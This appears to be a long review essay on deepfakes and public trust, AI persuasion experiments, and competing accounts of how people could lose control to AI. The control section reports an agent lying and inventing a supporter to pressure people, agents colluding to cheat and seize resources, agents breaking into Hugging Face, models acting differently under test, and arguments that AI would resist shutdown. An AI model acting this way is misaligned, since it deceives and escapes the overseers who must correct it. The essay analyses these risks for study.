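Habgood-Coote's main objection is that nobody ever trusted recordings the way Rini describes. He compares a camera to a thermometer. People who rely on a thermometer also rely on the manufacturer who designed it and whoever maintains it, even if they never think about them. Similarly, people can trust a news photograph because newsrooms treat faking as unprofessional and punish it. In his view, deepfakes add more rule-breaking to a practice that has always had some, but they can't take away a guarantee of honesty that cameras never provided by themselves.

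He draws many examples from the history of photography. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of ghosts, the *New York World* asked who could ever trust a photograph again. Two years later, Eugène Appert photographed actors posing as members of the Paris Commune, pasted the real Communards' heads onto their bodies, and sold the results as pictures of the Commune's atrocities. Some footage of naval battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898 showed toy boats. Newspapers routinely touched up photographs.

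Photographers dealt with this without a technical fix. Those who worked for newspapers began to present themselves as professionals committed to the facts, and "faker", once a neutral word for someone who used a common technique, became an insult. Habgood-Coote thinks something similar could work for deepfakes. He suggests making "deepfake" a term of criticism, closing forums, taking down free tools and stopping people from making money from deepfake pornography. He still expects deepfakes to harm women and racial minorities most, often through videos that fool nobody.

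Rini's paper contains a partial answer. She doubts that nineteenth-century habits of trust would work in a world of instant global communication. Nobody can sack an anonymous account the way a newspaper could sack a photographer who faked a picture. Habgood-Coote also says that Fallis has identified only a change in degree. That is true, but the fall from 85 percent to 25 percent is still large enough to reverse the verdict on the politician.

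The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If a news agency checks its footage and punishes fakery, its videos might keep a ratio of 50 while those from unknown accounts fall to 3. Viewers who knew the difference would lose little. But the information would be shared only if people who disagree about politics trusted some of the same agencies, which a professional code can't ensure.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept Fallis's arithmetic but deny that the loss is serious. They compare videos to the bright stripes of the venomous coral snake, which some harmless milk snakes imitate. The imitators make stripes a less reliable warning, yet predators still avoid striped snakes, partly because a predator that ignores the stripes may die, while one that avoids a harmless snake only misses a meal. Likewise, if most fakes were funny videos of cats, people would do better to keep trusting videos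 and sometimes be fooled by a harmless fake.

They think several other things keep signals honest. Buyers and sellers on eBay both want accurate pictures, fakers face punishment, and faking takes more effort than filming. Fakers also need people to keep trusting video, because otherwise their fakes are useless. That last point holds only for fakers who want to be believed. As Rini notes, some authoritarian governments put out conflicting stories so that people will stop trusting any source, and such a government loses nothing when trust in video collapses.

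The part of this defence that has held up worst is the claim that convincing fakes take a lot of effort. In 2022 Atencia-Linares and Artiga wrote that a convincing deepfake required a graphics processor, a lot of footage of the target and skill in editing and dubbing. Habgood-Coote called most deepfakes "superbly janky" and cited one from that year in which Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky's head sat off-centre on his neck. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, argued that the technology was not especially good for making believable political misinformation. By late 2025 anyone with access to a product such as OpenAI's Sora 2 could type a description and get a realistic clip with speech. Atencia-Linares and Artiga had accepted that people might stop relying on videos if faking became as easy as filming. It is now nearly that easy, so the defence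 depends mostly on punishment and common interest.

### Supply and demand

Other critics of the alarm think it misjudges what limits misinformation. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who work on communication and psychology, dispute the fears that generative AI will make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personal.

On quantity, they argue that false stories were already plentiful and easy to produce, and that most people saw few of them. Most misinformation is consumed by a small minority, typically people who are strongly partisan or distrust institutions. They can already find as much as they want, so consumption is limited by demand. Someone who gets the news from two broadcasters and a family group chat will not notice a tenfold increase in false articles online unless some reach the broadcasters or the chat.

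People who spread misinformation have long been able to edit a photograph or put a false caption on a real one, and tools that produce higher-quality fakes may not even help them. *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the argument, notes that a polished look can conflict with the aim of seeming authentic. A language model can write a different message for every voter, but it does not supply the advertising systems needed to deliver those messages, and many voters ignore the ones they receive.

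Simon and Altay (2025) returned to the subject in July with *Don't Panic (Yet)*, which argues that generative AI did not have the outsized effects on the 2024 elections that prominent people had predicted, and that older sources of influence mattered more. They write that persuading large numbers of people is difficult, and so is reaching the right ones, however capable the model. The "yet" in the title allows for a different conclusion later. The paper came out a few months before Sora 2 and half a year before the *Science* article on swarms, though neither removes the problem of getting people's attention.

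They also think the alarm does harm. In *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections* (2025), they argue that attention to AI can distract people from older threats to elections, such as rules that keep citizens from voting. In the 2023 article, they wrote that excessive warnings could also reduce trust in accurate news and overshadow harms such as fraud and fake pornography.

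The argument from demand is strongest against the fear that a flood of false articles will change what most people believe. It is weaker against swarms because it depends on people already knowing roughly what they want to read. A swarm is meant to change what people think everyone around them believes, which could change what they want to read. Still, a swarm whose personas talk mainly to each other persuades nobody, so its operator would also have to get them into conversations that real people care about.

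It barely affects Rini's argument, since people need only know that deepfakes exist to doubt a genuine recording. Simon, Altay and Mercier share her concern about people losing trust in accurate information, but they see the warnings as a possible cause. If they are right, articles about the infopocalypse could help cause the distrust that Ovadya and Warzel feared. On Rini's account, public disputes over real recordings would cause it anyway, and keeping quiet about deepfakes would only delay it.

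These views differ on two factual questions: whether synthetic media deceives people outside a few memorable cases, and whether the doubt it creates spreads to true information. The argument from demand would be much weaker if fakes regularly fooled people who had not gone looking for them. Rini's argument would still hold if hardly anyone fell for deepfakes, but not if people who know all about them trusted genuine recordings as much as they ever did.

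## Views of how people could lose control

People who argue about control disagree about who would end up with it, whereas people who argue about deepfakes mostly agree on what could be lost. Some expect AI systems to seize control. Others expect people to lose it gradually until nobody has it, or think companies and governments are already accumulating it. Still others think people will keep it because institutions adopt new technology slowly.

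### Takeover by AI systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the best-known case for takeover in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start with how companies build AI. Engineers set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, give it tasks, and use an automatic procedure to nudge the numbers towards values that would have scored better on those tasks. The finished model performs well, but nobody chose its aims or can reliably work them out from the numbers.

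Their main comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and a taste for sugar and fat helped when food was scarce. People now eat ice cream, invent calorie-free sweeteners and use contraception, none of which does much to spread their genes. A model trained for high scores might likewise come to pursue something that went along with high scores during training but no longer does once the model has new options.

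A system is less likely to achieve almost any aim if someone switches it off or retrains it, and more likely to if it has money, computers and freedom to act. A capable enough system therefore has a reason to resist correction, and to behave well until it can resist successfully. People would probably fail to stop it, because strong AIs should "fall well outside the human capability range", as MIRI puts it. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would not get a second attempt.

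Paul Christiano gave a less certain version at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he told the audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would "call the shots" and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

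Christiano's explanation also begins with how models are scored in training. In Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he and his host, Geoffrey Hinton, explain that training rewards a model for getting a high score, which is different from teaching it to help people. In September Christiano had written that this kind of training could lead AI agents to undermine human control, gather resources and cover their tracks, according to *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng). He thought recent incidents had made this more than a theory. In one incident he described in Toronto, a Claude agent in a British safety test lied to people who stood in its way and invented a supporter to put pressure on them.

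Christiano's estimates are easy to confuse. Wells reports "something like a coin flip" over three years, if companies develop AI as fast as they can. For the next year alone, his figure is about 10 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He also sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year, as Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano*. If only such a system could take over, the two figures imply a roughly 30 percent chance (0.10 / 0.33) that, if it existed, it would do so within the year. This is approximate because the 10 percent may allow for a slowdown. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, applied the coin flip to "the next year or so", a much shorter period than the three years Wells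 reported.

Many critics accept that a takeover is possible but reject the certainty in the book's title. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* calls takeover plausible but finds Yudkowsky's case for putting it above 98 percent unconvincing. One reason for doubt comes from Christiano himself, who has argued that animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than evolution is, because breeders pick the animals they want while evolution had no plan. People who carefully bred for friendliness and obedience would probably get them, at least until the animals became far more capable than any human. Models also learn from vast amounts of human writing, so training can build on ideas such as honesty and consent, whereas early humans had no idea of genetic fitness for natural selection to build on.

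One objection to the puppy comparison is that a puppy doesn't know when someone is testing it. Christiano told his audience that AI systems can recognise a test and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Similarly, a breeder who selected dogs for their conduct at shows might get dogs that behave well only at shows. Takeover therefore remains a serious possibility, though this argument doesn't support the 98 percent figure.

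Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, point to groups of agents at OpenAI that worked together over the summer to cheat on tasks and get resources and internet access. These incidents are good evidence for the argument's claim that capable systems will deceive people and get around restrictions, but weaker evidence for its claim that they have lasting aims of their own, because cheating on a task is still a way of finishing what somebody asked for.

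### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a way people could lose control that doesn't require a hostile AI system. They argue that states and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without people. Workers pay taxes and can strike, and soldiers and clerks can refuse orders. Even a ruler who doesn't care about the public has to keep enough people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

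AI makes companies and governments need people less, one decision at a time. A company that lets AI set its prices and manage its suppliers can undercut one that waits for a committee, so companies stop using committees for these decisions. As AI does more of the work, governments collect less tax from wages and more from the companies that own the systems. They can also administer and police a country with fewer people who might object. Elections may continue, but governments have less to fear from ignoring voters. Companies can spend the money they gain on lobbying and on shaping what people watch and read, which makes further steps in this direction easier.

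Suppose a government gets 70 percent of its income from taxes on wages. A general strike would threaten most of its budget. If AI reduced that share to 20 percent, the same strike would threaten much less of the budget, so strikers would have less leverage. Political scientists have long argued that rulers of states that live on oil revenue similarly have less need to bargain with their citizens.

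Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks the evidence so far goes against this story, or at least against it happening so fast. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says that someone who expected AI to displace people, if told five or ten years ago what today's systems can do, would have predicted far more joblessness and disempowerment than there has been. Ball works for a company that sells AI, but his comparison is fair. He accepts that he could be wrong. If companies run entirely by AI begin to beat human competitors, he says, many basic principles of liberalism "may well have to go out the window".

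A fall in employment may be a late sign that people are losing control. Workers lose bargaining power once their employer could replace them with AI, which may be years before it does. The share of public revenue that comes from taxes on wages would probably give an earlier warning than the unemployment rate.

People could also vote, while their votes still count, to tax AI companies, take a stake in them or reserve some decisions for humans. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that each measure puts the country or company that adopts it at a disadvantage against rivals that do not. The disagreement is largely about whether governments can agree on such limits before their need for people shrinks too far.

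### Companies and governments that use AI on people

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna object to both stories because they give AI the role that Bender and Hanna think managers and owners play. They argue that "AI" is mainly a marketing label for many kinds of automation. They say that people who promise a machine paradise and people who predict a machine apocalypse both exaggerate what AI can do and make the companies that sell it look more important. *Artificial Power*, a 2025 report from the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, similarly stresses that employers, landlords and public offices often use AI on people, whether or not those people use it themselves.

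On this view, some people lose control to other people. Building the largest models takes so much money, data and computing power that only a few companies can do it. Employers and governments then buy access and use the models to sort job applicants, set shifts or review benefit claims. The clerk cannot explain a decision to the person it affects, and the supplier refuses to because its method is a trade secret. Everyone involved can then blame the computer. Talk of machines taking over makes that excuse easier, because it describes people's choices as the technology's actions.

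Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that people can lose control even to a simple automated system. In the second half of the 2010s, the government sent hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients demands for money, many of which they did not owe. The system spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year, even if their hours had varied. Officials had approved this simple calculation, and recipients had to prove the debts wrong. The government abandoned the method after legal challenges and repaid the money.

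The critique is weaker when it assumes that AI systems are feeble or do what their owners want. Skepticism about what AI can do is harder to defend now that it has produced major results in mathematics this year. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to The Harvard Crimson. OpenAI did not want them to do this. When a company can't control its own systems, it doesn't gain all the control that other people lose.

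Bender and Hanna's side can reply that people chose to train those agents, gave them their tools and ran the test, and that a regulator can fine a company but not a model. This is a persuasive argument that people are responsible, but it doesn't settle whether they are in control, because an owner can be fully to blame for something they can no longer stop. Whether takeover warnings distract people from present harms is a separate question about how audiences react.

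### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people will largely stay in control. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They distinguish three stages, in which people invent a method, develop useful products from it, and adopt those products across society. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last is usually the slowest. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers.

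AI spreads even more slowly in high-risk uses, because hospitals, banks and airlines face regulators and lawsuits. That gives institutions time to learn from small failures. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI by deciding what it should do, restricting what it can reach, and checking the results. They also distinguish capability from power, arguing that a very capable system becomes dangerous only if people give it the means to act, which people can refuse to do.

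Events in 2026 only partly support this view. Ball's observation about jobs matches what Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted, with capabilities running well ahead of their effects on the economy. But AI companies themselves have adopted AI very quickly, which fits the view less well. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90 percent of its codebase in September and was speeding up work on the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). AI companies can adopt AI unusually easily because their staff know the tool well and can quickly test whether code works, advantages that a hospital lacks.

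But a takeover could happen before hospitals adopt AI. Christiano argues, as Patel reports, that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be too capable for people to control. If he is right, the slow spread of AI through the economy protects people against bad products and job losses, but does little to prevent a loss of control in a handful of laboratories. The methods that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as limited permissions and monitoring, also failed to contain the agents at OpenAI, a company with more expertise than almost any of its customers. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that every new technology has accidents and that these agents did not end up in charge of anything.

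Slow institutions also take longer to respond to problems. Ball expects governments to build much of their oversight of advanced AI "in a state of crisis". According to Gibbs, Christiano told his audience that the world may already be unable to slow AI down well enough, and he wanted companies to stop training bigger models until it could. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on failures arriving slowly enough for people to learn from each one. The incidents of 2026 came within a few months of each other, and Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien write that the public did not learn how serious the July attack had been until August.

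### The dispute of November 2026

People could also lose control by giving it to AI. In October, Ball told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would end up running companies and governments. He said people shared it because they thought this was inevitable, not because they thought it was good. "I despise the silent consensus," he added. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he preferred it to everyone dying.

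The argument became public on November 25, when Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions as saying that some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She connected this with earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February that people would "really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety were at stake. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

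Rivals had already spoken up for human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's Sam Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." At a conference that month, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Among politicians, Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, said that God had given dominion over the Earth to people, "not to robots, not to agents".

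Amodei replied the same day. He wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will", a phrase that echoed the headline in Axios. He said society should not give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, reports that he called letting AI govern "a terrible idea". Altman used the same words. Amodei took a mixed view of letting AI finish particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He also thought people might need to limit how independently AI builds the next generation of AI.

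Amodei then accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". In Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Amodei says they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by the article, saying it "speaks for itself". The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed the earlier remarks that Mills quoted. Everyone involved had commercial interests, and Anthropic had gone public only the week before.

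Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is clear in his own examples but harder to apply in public offices. An AI system that reads benefit claims, checks the evidence and sends out the decisions has completed a task from start to finish, but to a person whose claim it rejects, it has also governed. Enough delegated tasks of this kind would add up to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, even if every executive had spoken against a handover.

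Some critics think the executives agree because none of them has a plan. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), finds Amodei's reply consistent with his other public statements, but complains that the companies reject a handover and then offer only "applause light terms". He thinks the only workable alternative is not to build superintelligence. Boaz Barak of OpenAI proposes a middle course, in which people use AI to monitor AI and keep dangerous systems in check. According to Mowshowitz, Barak also says the companies are not currently on course to achieve this.

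### How the two fears connect

One argument holds that people need shared information to regain control once they have lost it. Enough of them have to notice the loss, agree roughly on its cause, and act through an institution that still answers to them. Noticing and agreeing both require facts that people on different sides accept. If synthetic media and distrust leave people without such facts, a society could be unable to regain control even while its courts and elections still worked.

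Christiano described how this could happen in a crisis. Suppose a government takes drastic action to shut down an AI system that is resisting it. According to Gibbs, the system could recruit human allies and "create confusion about what is happening". An ordinary person would then be unable to tell whether the crisis was caused by the AI, a government abusing AI, or technology companies abusing AI, and would have no evidence to decide between the takeover story and the human power story.

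The historian Yuval Noah Harari imagines a slower version. His biggest fear, as Castro reports it, is that in five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". In his account, finance, politics and science become too complicated to follow, so people could have accurate records of every decision and still not understand them. This could happen without any fakery, so better detection of deepfakes, which would help with Christiano's crisis, would not help here.

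The argument holds only if synthetic media does real damage to shared information, which Simon, Altay and Mercier dispute, and if correcting mistakes depends on what the general public believes, which it often doesn't. Robodebt ended because people brought cases and lawyers examined the calculation. Most Australians never had to agree on how the debts had come about. A few trusted institutions where evidence still counts, such as courts and auditors, may be enough to correct mistakes, provided the people who lose accept their findings.

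How much the public can do also depends on how fast people lose control. Christiano thinks AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. Public debate rarely produces a law in that time, even when nobody disputes the facts, so in a fast takeover the knowledge of a few officials and engineers would matter more than everyone else's. Gradual disempowerment would give the public years to react, but it would produce few events dramatic enough to alert anyone, so people would depend more on trustworthy statistics about jobs, taxes and who makes decisions.

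People might not need to agree on the cause to support the same measure. Someone who distrusts AI companies and someone who fears the machines could both vote to halt a new model. Castro cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 57 percent of Americans opposed having a data centre built in their community, and these opponents can work together whether they worry about electricity bills or superintelligence. They stop agreeing when their remedies conflict. Emergency government powers are a sensible response to a rogue system but a terrible one if the government is abusing the system, which is why the confusion in Christiano's example would do so much harm.

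Shared facts may not be enough to keep AI under control. The employee who spoke to Teslo had better information about AI than almost anyone, and had concluded that nobody could stop it. Workers at competing companies can all see the same danger and carry on because each expects the others to. Insiders may not have all the facts either, because they rely on tests to learn what their systems will do. If the systems behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, people could agree on every published result and still be wrong about how much control they have.

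## Whether synthetic media deceives people

The warnings about shared information rest partly on the claim that synthetic media regularly deceives people. Being deceived could mean failing to notice that a video is fake, believing what it claims, changing an opinion because of it, or voting differently, and none of these guarantees any of the others. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on whether people notice fakes but have almost no good evidence on whether fakes change votes.

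### How researchers measure detection

In a typical experiment, people look at a mixture of genuine and fake items and say which are which. The hit rate is the share of fakes that a person calls fake, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine items they call fake. A high hit rate alone doesn't show that a person can tell fake from genuine, because someone who calls everything fake has a hit rate of 100%.

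Suppose two people each judge 100 fake and 100 genuine videos, and both catch 80 of the fakes. One wrongly rejects 20 of the genuine videos and the other rejects 70, so the first judges 80 percent of all the videos correctly and the second 55 percent. The first person has discernment, which is the ability to believe true items more than false ones, while the second catches fakes mostly by being suspicious of videos in general.

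Psychologists often combine the two rates into one score:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 80 percent becomes 0.84. The discerning person scores 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.7, and the suspicious one scores 0.84 − 0.52, or about 0.3. Someone who guesses scores 0, no matter how often they answer "fake".

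Training can look more effective than it is if researchers report only the hit rate, the share of fakes that people correctly identify. If a lesson raises the hit rate from 50 to 70 percent but also raises the share of real items called fake from 30 to 50 percent, people have learned to say "fake" more often and are hardly any better at telling fake from real.

### How well people do

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with about 86,000 participants. Average accuracy was 55.54 percent, and the margin of error included 50 percent, the accuracy expected from guessing. Accuracy was about 62 percent for audio, 57 for video, 53 for images and 52 for text. Help such as training with feedback or an AI assistant raised average accuracy to about 65 percent.

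These figures are now dated. The preprint *As good as chance* relied on searches for papers in June and October 2024, about a year before Sora 2 came out. An average over so many papers also mixes crude fakes with excellent ones.

Newer tests give similar results for still images. In a large study the University of Florida (2026) reported in February, participants did no better than chance at picking out AI-generated faces, while detection software was up to 97 percent accurate. On video, the software did no better than chance, while people did better. Movement may give viewers more clues, or the software may have been poorly suited to video. Either way, a detector that works well on photographs may not work on video.

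Microsoft's AI for Good Lab got a somewhat higher figure, 62 percent, from an online quiz in 2025. About 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements of whether images were real or AI-generated. They did better with portraits than with landscapes. People who choose to take such a quiz are probably more interested in the subject than most, so the result may overstate how well the general public can tell the difference.

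In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Nadine Lavan and colleagues (2025) found that listeners judged 58 percent of cloned voices to be human and caught the other 42 percent. They judged 62 percent of real voices to be human, a false alarm rate of 38 percent. Together, these rates give a d′ of about 0.1, barely better than guessing. Listeners caught 59 percent of synthetic voices that were not copied from a particular person.

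Laboratory scores don't transfer directly to everyday life. Study participants know that some items are fake, whereas someone scrolling through a feed may not be thinking about fakes at all and will probably notice fewer of them. Fakes also usually make up a large share of the items in a study but are rare in a feed, where a larger share of a viewer's suspicions will therefore be wrong. A fairly good viewer might catch 70 percent of fakes and wrongly reject 30 percent of genuine items. In a feed of 1,000 items with 10 fakes, this viewer would flag 7 fakes and 297 genuine items, so about 98 percent of the flagged items would be genuine. Judging each item by eye is therefore a poor defence even for people who are better at it than average.

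### Noticing a fake and believing its claim

In the 2026 race for a US Senate seat in Texas, the Republican Ken Paxton released a realistic ad in which an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, delivered some of Talarico's most controversial lines. A test of whether viewers can detect AI footage would count someone who thought the ad was real as deceived, even if they came away with a fairly accurate idea of what Talarico had said. It would not count someone who saw at once that the footage was AI but still liked him less after watching it. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Nate Persily of the Stanford Law AI Initiative warns that people who consume more artificial media may also care less about what is true, which a detection test would not measure either.

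People can also fail to recognize a fake and still not believe what it shows. They may already know the claim is false, distrust whoever posted it, or barely pay attention.

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger directly tested whether people believe deepfakes. They gave thousands of Americans a news feed containing an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren. Participants were randomly assigned to receive the scandal as a deepfake video, a fake audio recording or text. More than four in ten of those who saw the deepfake believed the scandal had happened, but so did about the same share of those who heard the audio or read the text. The deepfake also did not make people feel worse about Warren than the other versions did.

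This result is worrying because it suggests that people believe scandals easily, but it weakens the case that video is especially deceptive. It fits the argument that the supply of convincing fakes was never the main limit on misinformation. In a second experiment, participants tried to tell real political clips from deepfakes. Their partisanship greatly affected how well they judged the real clips but had very little effect on how well they judged the fakes.

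The Warren experiment used deepfakes from 2020. A newer experiment compared synthetic and genuine media. According to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*, researchers at Utah Valley University showed 632 Americans a fictional ballot initiative and asked how they would vote on it. Deepfake videos swayed them as much as real media did. People have no loyalties or prior knowledge about an invented measure, so they are unusually easy to persuade. The result applies better to an obscure local proposition than to a presidential race.

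### Persuasion in conversation

AI can also mislead people without imitating anyone. The largest experiments on this used text conversations, which have no face or voice to inspect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes paying 76,977 British adults to discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

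The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message that a model had written. GPT-4o's initial effect was around 10 points, and 36 to 42 percent of it, or about 4 points, remained a month later.

Some of the factors behind the best-known fears about AI persuasion mattered less than expected. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point to the persuasive effect. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, less than half the difference between two versions of GPT-4o of the same size. The more effective methods also needed few resources. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would persuade best, and used it to choose a small open model's replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points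 to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o, and the small model could run on a laptop.

Giving people a lot of information was the most persuasive strategy. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values did less well. Across the eight strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

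The claims were often wrong, however. A model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and professional fact-checkers rated a sample of them to check its ratings. The model rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

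The researchers estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Such a system would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, of which six or seven, or nearly 30 percent, would be inaccurate. The average conversation in the study contained about one inaccurate claim.

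Lying does not appear to have made the models more persuasive. When the team told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims, the number of false ones made no detectable difference. The errors look more like a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly. A campaign that wanted only to persuade people could therefore spread a good deal of false information without intending to.

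In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether conversations with AI models changed voters' views of real candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the usual estimate for video ads in the previous two presidential elections. A model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by around 10 points. The models became less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In all three countries, the models arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims.

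Models have also improved relative to people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four former world champions. AI was more persuasive than all of them. The debaters presumably could not produce evidence nearly as quickly, though they might have done better in a spoken debate in front of an audience.

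Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that these effects would be as large outside an experiment, because few people volunteer for nine minutes of dense political argument. This seriously limits a campaign that has to start the conversation, but it is less of a problem for general-purpose chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people already consult every week, sometimes about politics.

### The elections of 2024

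Reviews published after the elections of 2024 found little sign that deepfakes had swayed results, though many commentators had expected them to. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. He found no evidence that they had meaningfully changed the results.

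Kapoor and Narayanan, who see AI as a normal technology, examined 78 political deepfakes from elections around the world in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. Half were not meant to deceive. Some campaigns had used AI openly, for example to translate a speech. They argued that people could have made much the same content as the deceptive half cheaply without AI. Simon and Altay reached a similar conclusion.

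These reviews are good evidence that effective fakes were not widespread in 2024, but weaker evidence about the present, because campaigns made little use of synthetic media that year. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks US political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 election cycle.

### The 2026 midterms

PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study that found campaigns were wary of generative AI because they feared a bad reaction from the media and the public. By November 2026, American campaigns had largely lost that reluctance. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party were behind 90 percent of the ads.

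The share of AI political ads with a disclaimer fell as spending on the ads grew. In May, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* reported that 48 percent of the AI ads the project had found carried a disclaimer. By early September the project had found 164 such ads, and 31 percent had a disclaimer, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The ads without one accounted for 78 percent of the money, so sponsors spent more per ad on them, on average, than on the labelled ads. In October, Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) counted 220 ads, 27 percent of them with a disclaimer. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) also reported that more than 70 percent had no disclosure.

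The true share of undisclosed ads is probably higher, because the Wesleyan researchers found ads partly by searching for AI disclaimers, which favours labelled ads. They also relied on news reports and on their own staff noticing AI visuals, so they would have missed any unlabelled ad that nobody recognised as AI. The fall from 48 to 27 percent could partly reflect researchers getting better at finding unlabelled ads, rather than campaigns becoming less open.

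An AI ad without a label is not necessarily deceptive or illegal. Only 30 states require some form of disclaimer, and California's law exempts ads that aren't meant to harm a candidate or mislead voters. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* gives the example of Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, who used unlabelled AI videos in his own campaign. The Wesleyan count includes any ad that AI generated or enhanced, so the $187 million is what campaigns paid to show AI material and doesn't measure how many people it misled.

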